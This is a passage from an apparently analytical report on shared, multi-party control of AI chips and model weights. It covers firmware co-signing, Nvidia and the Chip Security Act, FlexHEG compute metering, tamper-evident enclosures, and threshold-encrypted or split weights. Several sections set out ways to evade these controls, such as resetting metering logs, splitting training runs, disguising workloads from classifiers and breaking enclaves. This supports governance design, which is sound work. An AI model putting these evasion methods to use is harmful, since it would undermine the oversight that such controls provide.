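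Nvidia cannot seize a Microsoft data centre just by signing new firmware, because Microsoft, as the operator, has to install it and can refuse. To remove the rule, Microsoft would need Nvidia's signature or a successful attack on the chip. In practice, the 3-of-5 rule would become "any three of the five keyholders, or the operator and Nvidia together". Anyone who stole the signing key could take Nvidia's place, as could a government that ordered Nvidia to sign. Microsoft and Nvidia are both American, so the US government could put pressure on both.

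Even a small chance of this would outweigh the protection that the keyholders provide, as would a flaw in signing software that they all used. Adding keyholders would not help, because the operator and Nvidia would not need any of their signatures.

Google's AI chips, called TPUs, concentrate control further. Google designs them and runs most of them in its own data centres, so one company both approves the firmware and decides whether to install it. If TPU firmware contained a signature rule, Google could remove it without asking anyone, whereas a buyer of Nvidia chips would have to involve a supplier.

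### Taking the rule out of one company's hands

The most direct remedy is co-signed firmware, which the chip accepts only if Nvidia and a set number of outside parties have signed it. The co-signers would need access to the source code and a way to confirm that the finished file matches it, because otherwise they couldn't know what they were approving. They would also have to respond quickly to serious security flaws, since every chip would stay vulnerable until enough of them had signed the fix. Deadlock could therefore block firmware updates as well as workloads.

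Existing GPUs can't fully enforce a rule that several parties must sign the firmware. An update could require the extra signatures, but the permanent code that starts the chip would still accept firmware signed by Nvidia alone. The separate Microchip controller on some boards might in principle hold the other parties' keys and prevent the GPU from starting without their signatures. However, the machine's owner could try to replace the controller, since it is a separate component on the circuit board.

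The root of trust is the small part of a chip that every later check depends on, and outsiders can't fully inspect the one in Nvidia's GPUs. An open root of trust addresses this secrecy, and OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for one. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend them for the processor that would enforce rules on an AI chip. Google, Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia itself founded the Caliptra project in 2022.

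Publishing the design lets rival governments look for hidden weaknesses, but Nvidia stays in control if the root of trust accepts only Nvidia's signature. Caliptra's firmware can carry a signature from the chip's owner as well as the vendor's, which shows that requiring two signatures is practical. For distributed control, the additional signatures would have to come from people other than the owner.

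Designers could also build the keyholders' public keys and the circuit that checks their signatures into the silicon, as the embedded off-switch does, so that no firmware update could remove the check. But nobody could repair a mistake in the check, and the circuit would have to control something the chip can't work without. Otherwise, new firmware could route work around it.

Each of these remedies would take time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years. Co-signing could be easier to engineer than a new meter, but it would still require new chips, and Nvidia would have to agree to give up sole control of its product.

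### When the owner of the machine is the adversary

In October 2025, academic researchers published work that used physical access and cheap equipment to undermine this class of protection. Intel did not change its security promises in response, and its notice on the work, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's position also affects Nvidia's customers, because confidential computing on an H100 depends on the main processor's protection.

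That boundary is reasonable for most cloud customers. They worry about hackers who break in over the network, or a curious administrator. Physical tampering with the server is an unlikely threat, because customers can count on the cloud company to guard its buildings and protect its reputation.

Under distributed control, the most likely attacker is someone who has possession of the server, such as a company that wants to escape its co-signers or a government that has just occupied a data centre. That attacker has unlimited physical access and can work on one machine for months. The other keyholders could not rely on a protected program inside that machine, or on the reports the program sends them. If the chipmaker considers such attacks out of scope, the keyholders can't count on the chipmaker to fix the weakness.

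O'Gara and colleagues set a much higher standard in their report on a 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They consider strong protection against tampering essential, potentially against attackers with the resources of a state. Current confidential computing does not meet that standard. Until something does, the other parties would need their own inspectors or sensors at the site, although inspectors could not stop soldiers from taking it over.

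### Nvidia's changing position

Nvidia published its post against kill switches in early August 2025. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that China's regulator had already summoned the company over alleged security risks, so Nvidia had to reassure foreign buyers as well as answer American lawmakers.

In that post, Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls but objects to a hardwired kill switch, which it calls "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Distributed control is meant to be beyond the user's control, so by objecting to that, Nvidia rejects its goal. Nvidia's objection to permanence is stronger, because a defect in a fixed circuit would last as long as the chip.

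Fleet Intelligence began as an opt-in service, the kind of tool Nvidia favours. In December 2025, the company said that customers install the software themselves and that it cannot change how a GPU operates. Nvidia also repeated that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use the tool, which lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported that chief executive Jensen Huang was to face Congress the next day, and cited Bloomberg's view that the company had moved away from its past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location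 Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

Nvidia turned an optional service into a requirement for some customers within a year, while under pressure from one government. That is a legitimate business decision, but it shows how a rule that depends on Nvidia's firmware could change without keyholders in other countries having any say.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 in response to smuggling and would make some checks on exported chips compulsory. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. By comparison, Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs worldwide when Nvidia announced its new requirement.

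The bill's supporters said from the start that the necessary technology existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review. He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, so the evidence is a cosponsor's recollection.

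As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to a vote but not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the previous day to attach it and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed to attach them, and Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. Politico described the move as Scott's first signal of support (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Negotiators had not yet released the final text.

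The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March is fairly permissive. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure such as periodic audits, so the department could comply without changing the chips. It would also have to set up a system for reporting suspected diversion and tampering. Stronger mechanisms might take four years, two for the department to assess them and up to two more to require them. Rehman objects that periodic inspections need not be unannounced, so companies could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive.

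### Why location checks are not shared control

The most promising way to check a chip's location remotely is to time a signal's round trip between the chip and a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, compared this method with satellite positioning, video inspections and several others. According to Tavenner's interview with one of them, only signal timing and physical inspections met all their criteria, including security and accuracy. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did.

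Even so, Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A location estimate that precise can help show that a chip has left Malaysia for China, but it can't identify who is using the chip or what program it is running, and the chip works whether or not anyone has approved the job. The Act also covers only chips sent abroad or transferred within foreign countries, so a company or president who misused a cluster in Texas would not break its location rules.

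Location data could still support a shared scheme, because keyholders need to know about chips outside their control. Rehman notes that the committee's text allows, but doesn't require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. A hidden cluster would be harder to build if other governments could see that record, but if only the department could see it, the record would add to the US government's advantage.

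Legislators could also use location checks to disable chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could make it possible to deactivate chips found in prohibited countries. Foster plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Several independent parties could sign each licence, but if one department issued them all, the United States would have its own off-switch.

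## FlexHEG: metering workloads so that only the largest need approval

Keyholders can't review every job that AI chips run. The embedded off-switch avoids this problem by licensing whole chips for days at a time, which leaves the operator free to choose what the chips do. For keyholders to judge particular workloads, the system has to pick out the few that matter and let the rest start without a signature. This requires metering, which is measuring how much computation a workload uses, usually in FLOP.

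The most developed plan for this is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a sealed unit around an AI chip that checks its workloads against agreed rules. The idea came from David Dalrymple (davidad), a researcher who imagined chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules by themselves, so that no authority needed to know who owned them or where they were. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned a three-part study of the idea. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, concludes that Dalrymple's version is probably out of reach for now, because a chip can't observe malicious intent and nobody could justify so much trust in hardware that has no record of real use. Early versions would therefore need physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of the chips' owners and locations.

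### The guarantee processor and the secure enclosure

The guarantee processor is a small computer, ideally with a published design, that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre. It can read, encrypt or block the data going in and out, and sign statements about the chip's work. The secure enclosure is a casing around the AI chip and the guarantee processor that shows signs of tampering or reacts to it.

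*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) favours putting the guarantee processor on the only route for data and instructions into the chip, an arrangement it calls an interlock. The operator then can't run a job that bypasses the processor, and the chipmaker needn't disclose how the chip works inside. On existing servers, the interlock could be a modified version of the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Some operators already install their own controllers. But chips in the same rack also exchange data over faster links that bypass the controller, so the guarantee processor would need another way to monitor that traffic, such as reading the chips' memory.

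Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fast links to other GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting its memory traffic would take 11%, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure. Ansari notes that nobody has published the full overhead of passing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor.

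Designers could embed a fine conducting mesh in the enclosure's walls and monitor its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts the mesh. Other sensors would detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. If the unit detected an intrusion, it would erase its secret keys. It could also destroy the chip, for instance by discharging a large capacitor into it or triggering thousands of one-way electronic switches built into the circuit.

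Cooling and repairs make an AI chip harder to seal than a bank's security module. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so its enclosure must let air, liquid or heat through without leaving an opening for tools. Hardware also fails often in large clusters. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. If technicians can't open an enclosure, operators will have to keep spare chips inside it or replace whole units.

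### Counting one training run

Suppose the keyholders require approval for any training run above 10^26 FLOP. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, or roughly 3.5 × 10^19 a day, so reaching the limit takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 128 | 62 years |
| 1,000 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 9½ months |
| 32,000 | 90 days |
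| 100,000 | 29 days |

Most owners of AI chips would never come near the limit. The first part of the ARIA study suggests exempting small clusters altogether, provided the guarantee processors can confirm that each one has only a slow connection to the outside.

A company with 32,000 chips does need metering, and it can't simply add up 32,000 separate counters, because it may be running many unrelated jobs. The relevant figure is the amount of computation that went into one model. Petrie and Aarne's method finds it by attaching a log to the data:

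1. The operator turns each chip off and on again to clear its memory. The guarantee processor picks a new session number and starts its count at zero.
2. While the chip works, the processor adds the operations to its own entry in the log.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches the whole log.
4. The receiving processor compares the two logs entry by entry and keeps the higher figure for each chip.

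The entries in any chip's log then add up to the most computation that could have influenced the data on that chip. Separate entries are needed to avoid double counting when chips send results back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The total is 3,000. With a single running total, chip A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, and the error would grow with every exchange. With separate entries, B's log lists the 2,000 operations as chip A's, so chip A adds only B's 1,000.

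Each entry takes up about 28 bytes, so the log for 32,000 chips would be less than a megabyte. The log for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes that chips normally exchange.

On about the 90th day, the total reaches the limit of 10^26. The guarantee processors then block any operation that would exceed it, unless they hold a licence. A company planning a larger run would apply beforehand, and the licence could require several keyholders to sign, either separately or through a threshold signature. The keyholders could also change the limit by voting for a firmware update. The keyholders wouldn't have to see the model, because the processors can combine their logs into a signed statement that a run used less than a certain amount of compute.

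All of this assumes each guarantee processor can count its own chip's operations correctly. Petrie and Aarne suggest estimating the count from the chip's performance counters, instructions or power use, and comparing several of these measures to catch a false reading. The processor could also repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations. They would like it to be fast enough to recheck the output of one of the 192 compute units in a Blackwell chip. If it rechecked one result in 192 at random, an operator who falsified 1,000 results would escape detection about 0.5% of the time.

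### Ways round the count

The log tracks data only while the data stays among FlexHEG chips. An operator could save a half-trained model, discard its log and reload the model as if it were ordinary training data, which would restart the count at zero. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could record a digital fingerprint of all incoming data and accept large amounts only if an auditor had inspected them.

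It could instead delay unexplained data. With a limit of 10^26 and a delay of three months, a company trying to reach 10^27 in secret would need ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30). Even a delay of a few seconds might stop an operator from secretly linking two runs in parallel, because chips that train a model together exchange data constantly. But a three-month wait would also delay honest developers who need fresh data, so in practice many would have to submit to an audit.

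A developer can evade ordinary reporting rules by dividing a training run into pieces. Ansari cites a RAND model in which a developer disguises the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 separate runs of 10^22. FlexHEG makes this harder, because the pieces of one run have to send each other their results, and the logs are sent with the results. The same is true of training spread over distant sites, if every site has FlexHEG chips.

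A developer could still train several models that exchange no data during training and combine them afterwards. Each model would specialise in certain kinds of question, and a program would send each question to the right specialist. Each specialist could stay below the limit even though the whole system exceeded it. The ARIA study predicts that smaller specialists would perform worse, which would limit the benefit, and suggests that regulators look out for large numbers of similar training runs.

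Reusing an existing model is harder to judge. Ansari describes a loophole in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and uses its output to train a smaller model below the threshold. A FlexHEG log would count the teacher's training towards the smaller model, since it contributed to the result. But the same logic would put every slight modification of an approved 10^26 FLOP model above the limit, even though such modifications typically need less than 1% of the original compute. To avoid a flood of requests, the rule would have to subtract computation that the keyholders had already approved. The log's separate entries should make this possible.

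### A limit that goes out of date

Algorithmic progress steadily weakens a fixed limit. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, after three years a developer could match today's 8 × 10^26 FLOP model with a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would need no approval. The developer would need 32,000 H100s instead of 257,000 for 90 days.

The keyholders could lower the limit to keep up, but then they would have to review more ordinary work. Ansari cites a warning that thresholds low enough to catch dangerous small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects. Even a fixed limit would eventually catch more ordinary work, because the largest runs keep growing. Ansari quotes an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, if only the largest run in the world reaches the limit today, a run one-sixteenth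 the size of the largest will reach it in two years.

Whether the limit should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If it's meant to prevent anyone from gaining a certain dangerous ability, it has to fall as algorithms improve. Distributed control aims to stop one actor from getting far ahead of the others, so its limit could rise with the frontier. That would keep the number of approval requests manageable, but keyholders would have to agree on a new limit every year or so, and a company close to the limit would have an interest in the outcome.

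### Classifying workloads on ordinary chips

Chips without a guarantee processor will be in use for years. Operators or regulators can try to infer what those chips are doing from signs such as power draw, network traffic, and processor and memory use. Ansari reports that classifiers built from records of the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

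That is a good result for a cooperative setting, but keyholders would need much more. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which ten need approval, and a classifier judges each kind of job correctly 95% of the time. The classifier would find nine or ten of those ten jobs and wrongly flag about 500 others. The MIT result also concerns only whether a job is AI training at all, which is a simpler question. Finding the few very large runs requires information about how the machines work together, and Ansari notes that accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several cloud companies.

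Nobody has systematically tested how well these classifiers withstand deliberate disguise. A developer could add pointless work to smooth out a telltale pattern, then adjust the job until it passed. Petrie and Aarne point out that this is easiest if the developer knows how the classifier works. The classifier would be hard to keep secret from a state, and secrecy would defeat the purpose of an open design that rivals can inspect. They suggest storing the records and running improved classifiers on them later, which might deter a company that fears exposure but wouldn't deter a leader who expects to be in full control by then.

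Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect that classifying workloads by power use and similar signals would be difficult against a state, although temporary access to the operator's code would help. They find it more promising to limit what the chips can do. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast internal links and an outside connection that can carry text but is too slow for the updates that chips exchange in training. One full set of updates for a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3, takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a page of text takes a few kilobytes. Inspectors could check the connections without reading any code. But as with other caps on cluster size, each group could still run AI agents.

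### Why a fleet of running models is harder to recognise

Over 90 days, 32,000 busy chips answering customers' questions perform something like 10^26 operations. Yet FlexHEG's count for any one answer would barely exceed the count for the model itself, because copies of the model work separately and their logs never merge. Since FlexHEG measures the computation that went into each result, it can't measure how many copies are running.

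Agents that work together do exchange messages, and in principle the logs could be attached to them. But text takes up little data, and Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts of data to enter without explanation. An operator could send one agent's output outside the system and bring it back as if a customer had typed it. The ARIA study mentions this trick and suggests requiring an authenticated connection to a human user, which would be a heavy burden on ordinary businesses.

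The content of a workload doesn't reveal its purpose either. The same study gives the example of a model that looks for weaknesses in a computer system, where the chip can't determine whether someone intends to repair or exploit them. A million agents handling insurance claims and a million planning a purge of the civil service would both look like a large deployment of a language model.

One of the study's proposals would make this worse by letting authorities sign popular models in advance as safe. Anyone could then run those models without a licence, which would remove most routine requests but place no limit on the number of copies. The study acknowledges that permanent approvals would also be risky, because a model's dangers may become clear only after its release.

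Keyholders would do better to approve the scale of a deployment as well as the model. A guarantee processor can recognise a particular model and block it on chips that aren't on an approved list, so a licence could allow one model on up to 5,000 chips until the end of the month. Anyone who needed more would have to ask again. Large AI companies already run far more chips than that for ordinary customers, so they would need standing permission. Keyholders would then look for sudden growth or a change of use, and would need information from outside the chip to interpret what they saw, such as contracts, customer records or reports from staff.

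### How close FlexHEG is to working

Ansari's taxonomy of 20 mechanisms lists workload classification among those that cooperative operators could deploy now. On-chip metering and FlexHEG both require R&D, as does the embedded off-switch, and multiparty approval of training runs is in the lowest readiness category. A system in which several keyholders approve only the largest workloads would therefore combine one technology that still needs a prototype with another that still needs a detailed design.

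According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had manufactured the full FlexHEG design or tested it against physical attack. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside, but this is only a small part of the design. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a team could probably design and test one version within two years of starting, and then add it to existing chips. They expected most of the other methods they reviewed to need years of research.

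Petrie and Aarne estimate that deploying FlexHEG could take two to four years if it turns out to be easy to add to existing machines. If chipmakers have to build it in, the estimate is 3.7 to 7.9 years: one to four to add it to all leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 for older chips to become useless for frontier work. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the process would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing will stay concentrated enough to make such a requirement enforceable until some time between 2032 and 2036, so a slow rollout could finish after that.

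*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also states that most hardware doesn't yet support full governance on the chip. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable attackers, buyers must approach chipmakers while a new chip is still at the architecture stage, because they can't influence the design afterwards.

Commercial products now supply some of the parts FlexHEG needs. The ARIA study described confidential computing as limited to one GPU in early 2025. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends it across a rack of 72 GPUs and encrypts all the links between them. A cluster of 32,000 chips would fill about 450 such racks. This encryption could protect FlexHEG's logs as they pass between chips, but it doesn't count operations or stop a run at a limit.

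### Tamper-evident hardware and inspections

FlexHEG might never be ready if it had to be unbreakable. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, although nobody outside government knows what doing so would cost per device. Ansari's case for hardware that reveals tampering rather than preventing it depends on distinguishing three kinds of attacker.

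Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting rules will mostly look for weaknesses in software. Signed firmware and secure start-up can deal with many of these. Wealthy private groups in countries with lax enforcement might also disturb a chip's voltage or deduce its secret keys from its power use, so the hardware has to make cheating more expensive than obeying the rules. State laboratories can also open a chip, probe its wiring and edit individual circuits.

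But a state would have to repeat that work on thousands of chips, which Ansari considers economically implausible even for a very capable government. Attacking so many would also leave evidence. Nuclear inspections rely on the same effect, since International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can't physically prevent a country from diverting nuclear material but make it hard to do so unnoticed. For chips, the equivalent would be seals, cameras, a register of every device and occasional dissection of a sample.

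If a state had opened 5% of the enclosures in a cluster, inspectors who examined 100 at random would have a 99% chance of picking at least one of them. Even if they recognised tampering only half the time, they would still have a 92% chance of catching it. A state that wanted to use most of the cluster in secret would have to open far more than 5%.

Sampling works less well against sabotage during design or manufacture. A state involved in either could plant a weakness in every unit, for example by steering the designers towards an enclosure that a particular laser can penetrate. The seals would look normal, and if the weakness was in the design itself, inspectors who compared sample chips with the published design would find nothing wrong. Ansari regards such a supply-chain attack as the more serious threat from states.

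Evidence of tampering also deters only those who want to avoid detection. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident enclosures sufficient for checking past behaviour, but these wouldn't deter a state that breaks an agreement openly. To bind such a state, the enclosure would have to destroy the chip before anyone could disable the rules. Ansari's argument is about treaties between governments that want to preserve an agreement, so it doesn't cover a president who has already revealed the violation by sending troops into a data centre.

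Even so, the enclosures could slow that president down. Suppose 100 technicians each need an hour to open an enclosure and bypass the guarantee processor. If each of 32,000 chips has its own enclosure, the job takes 320 hours, or eight working weeks. If each enclosure holds a rack of 72 chips, the job takes less than five hours. The larger enclosures are easier to design and install, but they would leave the other parties almost no time to respond.

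## Encrypted model weights that several parties must unlock together

A company could also store its model's weights only in encrypted form, and several keyholders would have to cooperate before anyone could run them.

Weights are harder to control than chips because they are a file. Even the largest Llama 3, at about 800 gigabytes, fits on one large hard drive. A chip's licence can expire, but nobody can recall a copied file. Anyone who obtains a decrypted copy can run it on any machine with enough memory, without the keyholders' consent. But copying also lets the parties keep encrypted copies in several countries, so a government that seizes one site doesn't deprive the other parties of the model.

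It is hard to use the model while keeping it locked. The fastest method slows it by a few per cent but relies on hardware that a determined owner can break. The most secure methods need no trusted hardware but make the model thousands of times slower.

### Splitting the decryption key

In the method with the least overhead, the keyholders split a decryption key under an m-of-n rule and release the weights only into an attested trusted execution environment, or enclave. In threshold decryption, each holder applies a share of the key to one particular file, so nobody reassembles the key, as with threshold signatures.

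This example reuses the earlier key of 7, with holders 1 and 2 holding the shares 11 and 2. The arithmetic is now modulo 53 and uses powers of 16, which repeat every 13 steps. The public key is 16^7 = 49. To lock the weights, the developer picks a random number, say 4, and calculates 16^4 = 28 and 49^4 = 44. Software encrypts the weights with 44, stores 28 beside the encrypted file, and deletes the 4 and the 44.

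To unlock the file, holder 1 calculates 28^11 = 24 and holder 2 calculates 28^2 = 42. Applying the earlier weights of 2 and −1 means squaring the first result and dividing by the second. The square of 24 is 46, and 46 ÷ 42 is 44, since 44 × 42 leaves a remainder of 46. The result, 44, opens only this file, and nobody has calculated the secret number 7 to get it.

Anyone who receives both keyholders' results can read the weights, so each keyholder encrypts its result for the attested program alone. That program decrypts the model in protected memory, and the operator has only the encrypted file. Two colluding keyholders with a copy of the file can decrypt it anywhere under a 2-of-3 rule but learn nothing under a 3-of-5 rule. Once the keyholders have approved a session, though, an operator who can break the enclave can read the weights without further help from them.

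*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much protecting the processor slows a model. On an H100 GPU, protection reduced the number of words generated per second by 4–8%. On Intel processors the loss was usually under 10%, but the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 didn't fit in one processor's memory, and on two-processor machines the loss was 12–24%. These figures compare protected processors with unprotected ones of the same kind. In tests of models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, *SpliTEE* (2026) found that a protected Intel processor was about 14 times slower than an unprotected GPU, so large models need protected GPUs.

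### The custodian and the borrower

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, built a working example with the startup Mithril Security. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an AI custodian that owns a powerful model and a borrower that wants to run it on its own machines but can't be trusted with the weights. The custodian wants to hide the weights, measure how much the borrower uses the model, and be able to turn it off.

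Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* sets out the steps:

1. The custodian supplies a server with an enclave and sets a budget of queries.
2. The enclave starts without a model and sends the custodian an attestation report.
3. If the report is satisfactory, the two agree on an encryption key and the custodian sends the model.
4. Before answering each query, the enclave asks the custodian's server whether any budget remains.
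5. If the borrower has used up the budget, the custodian can grant more or refuse. If the custodian shuts down its server, the enclave refuses every query.

The last two steps are the most useful for shared control because they require the custodian to keep consenting after the model has arrived, so a borrower who disconnects from the network can no longer use the model.

The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a small medical-imaging model, on an Intel processor. The institute acknowledged that the system wasn't ready to deploy because it was too slow and still needed countermeasures against some hardware attacks. The system also had only one custodian, who could turn the model off or hand it to anyone. A committee could replace the custodian if the enclave's program required m signatures before accepting a model or a new budget, but neither organisation tested this.

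A later trial came closer to joint control. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how the nonprofit OpenMined put a model from Anthropic and a set of biology questions from the UK AI Safety Institute into one enclave. Anthropic couldn't read the questions, and the institute couldn't read the weights. The evaluation required a contribution from each side and took under two hours. The trial is a good precedent for two cooperative parties, but neither was trying to break into the enclave.

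### Cutting the model into pieces

Large models consist of layers, each of which processes the previous layer's output. Different parties can hold different layers and pass the results along, so nobody has the whole model. Software can already run a 70-billion-parameter model over the internet this way, at up to six tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one).

If three parties each hold a third of a model's layers, any one of them can stop the model. Two colluding parties have two thirds of it and can try to train a replacement for the rest. Spare copies of each piece reduce the risk of a stoppage but give a thief more chances to steal one. In an open network, a thief could also leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every piece.

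Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose a defence against that thief. They work at Pluralis Research, which wants volunteers to train models together and share the revenue, so it needs to stop any volunteer from taking the whole model. Their method repeatedly changes the pieces while keeping the model's output the same. Suppose one piece multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, for a total of 30. The first holder picks a random number, say 2, and tells the second. The first piece becomes 12 and the second 2.5, which still gives 30, and both holders delete the 2. A thief who combines the old 6 with the new 2.5 has a model that multiplies by 15 instead of 30. Real pieces contain large grids of numbers, and the method changes them with a random grid instead of a single number.

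On a model with 1 billion parameters, a change every 30 seconds increased response time by about 3% and memory use by 10%. Long and colleagues also joined mismatched pieces and retrained the result, which took at least 60% of the computation needed to train the model from scratch. The theft therefore saved at most 40% of that computation.

The protection depends on having many participants. If a model is split into 20 pieces with three copies of each, and machines switch pieces at random after every change, the paper's formula gives an attacker with 1% of the machines less than a one in a quadrillion chance of collecting a matching set within a year. An attacker with 10% is almost certain to succeed, unless the network keeps each participant on the same piece. A consortium of three governments would be far too small to be safe, because each would permanently hold a third of the model. The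 60% figure also wouldn't apply if two of them colluded, because neighbouring pieces taken at the same moment match.

Long and colleagues tested all this in simulations on single machines, so the 3% excludes real network delays. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reports severe attacks, some of which recovered the weights, on related schemes that split or shuffle a model without encrypting it. Long and colleagues also warn that if their method works, nobody can inspect the weights for dangerous behaviour or easily shut the model down.

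### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties run a model together without any of them seeing its weights. The full weights never exist in one place, even inside an enclave.

*PUMA* (2023), by Dong, Lu and colleagues, splits each weight into three random-looking numbers that add up to it and gives each of three parties two of them. For example, a weight of 5 might become 4, 8 and 6, which add up to 5 modulo 13. Party 1 holds 4 and 8, party 2 holds 8 and 6, and party 3 holds 6 and 4. To multiply the weight by a public input of 3, they triple their numbers modulo 13 to get 12, 11 and 5. These add up to 2, which equals 3 × 5 modulo 13. If the input is secret too, the parties have to exchange disguised intermediate results. Language models also need comparisons and exponentials, which take many rounds of messages.

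One party learns nothing about the weight, because the number it lacks could be anything. Any two parties have all three numbers and can rebuild the entire model. In PUMA, all three must take part in each multiplication of secrets, so any one of them can stop the service. Two parties can also capture a system with a 2-of-3 signature rule, but blocking it takes two parties rather than one. PUMA also assumes that the parties follow the protocol, even if they try to learn the secrets. Protection against parties that cheat adds considerably more overhead.

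In 2023, the three-party system PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. That is several thousand times slower than an unprotected GPU, which needs a few hundredths of a second. Using only two parties is slower still. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) lists 832 seconds for a two-party system on the same model, against 200 for PUMA.

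More recent systems are faster, mostly on small models. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) runs BERT-large, a 2018 language model with about 340 million parameters, in around three seconds on two servers. Each run uses up about 37 gigabytes of random data, which the paper assumes a trusted dealer will prepare in advance. A dealer who colluded with one server could expose the secrets. The design treats the weights as public by default and hides only the user's input.

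Das and colleagues reviewed 62 encrypted systems and found that no model larger than 13 billion parameters had been tested under full cryptographic protection, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. They project that a 70-billion-parameter model with this protection would take minutes to hours to produce each token. Only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems had directly comparable results, so small differences in reported speed mean little.

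Adding keyholders slows the calculation further. In one test of a tiny neural network in *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to four raised the delay from 0.5 to 1.8 seconds, excluding network delay. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tested groups of 11 to 63, so large committees are possible in principle, but even three parties would be far too slow for a frontier model.

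### Fully homomorphic encryption

With fully homomorphic encryption, one computer does all the arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted product, which only someone with the key can read. The computer can multiply each encrypted number only a limited number of times before refreshing it, a slow step called bootstrapping.

For shared control, the operator would hold the encrypted weights, and the keyholders would split the key and jointly decrypt each answer. Any m keyholders with a copy of the file could decrypt the model, so two colluding keyholders could do it under a 2-of-3 rule but would learn nothing under a 3-of-5 rule. The operator could also submit parts of the model for decryption and call them answers, because encrypted answers and encrypted weights look alike. Homomorphic encryption doesn't prove that the operator did the right calculation,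 so the keyholders would need separate proof of that.

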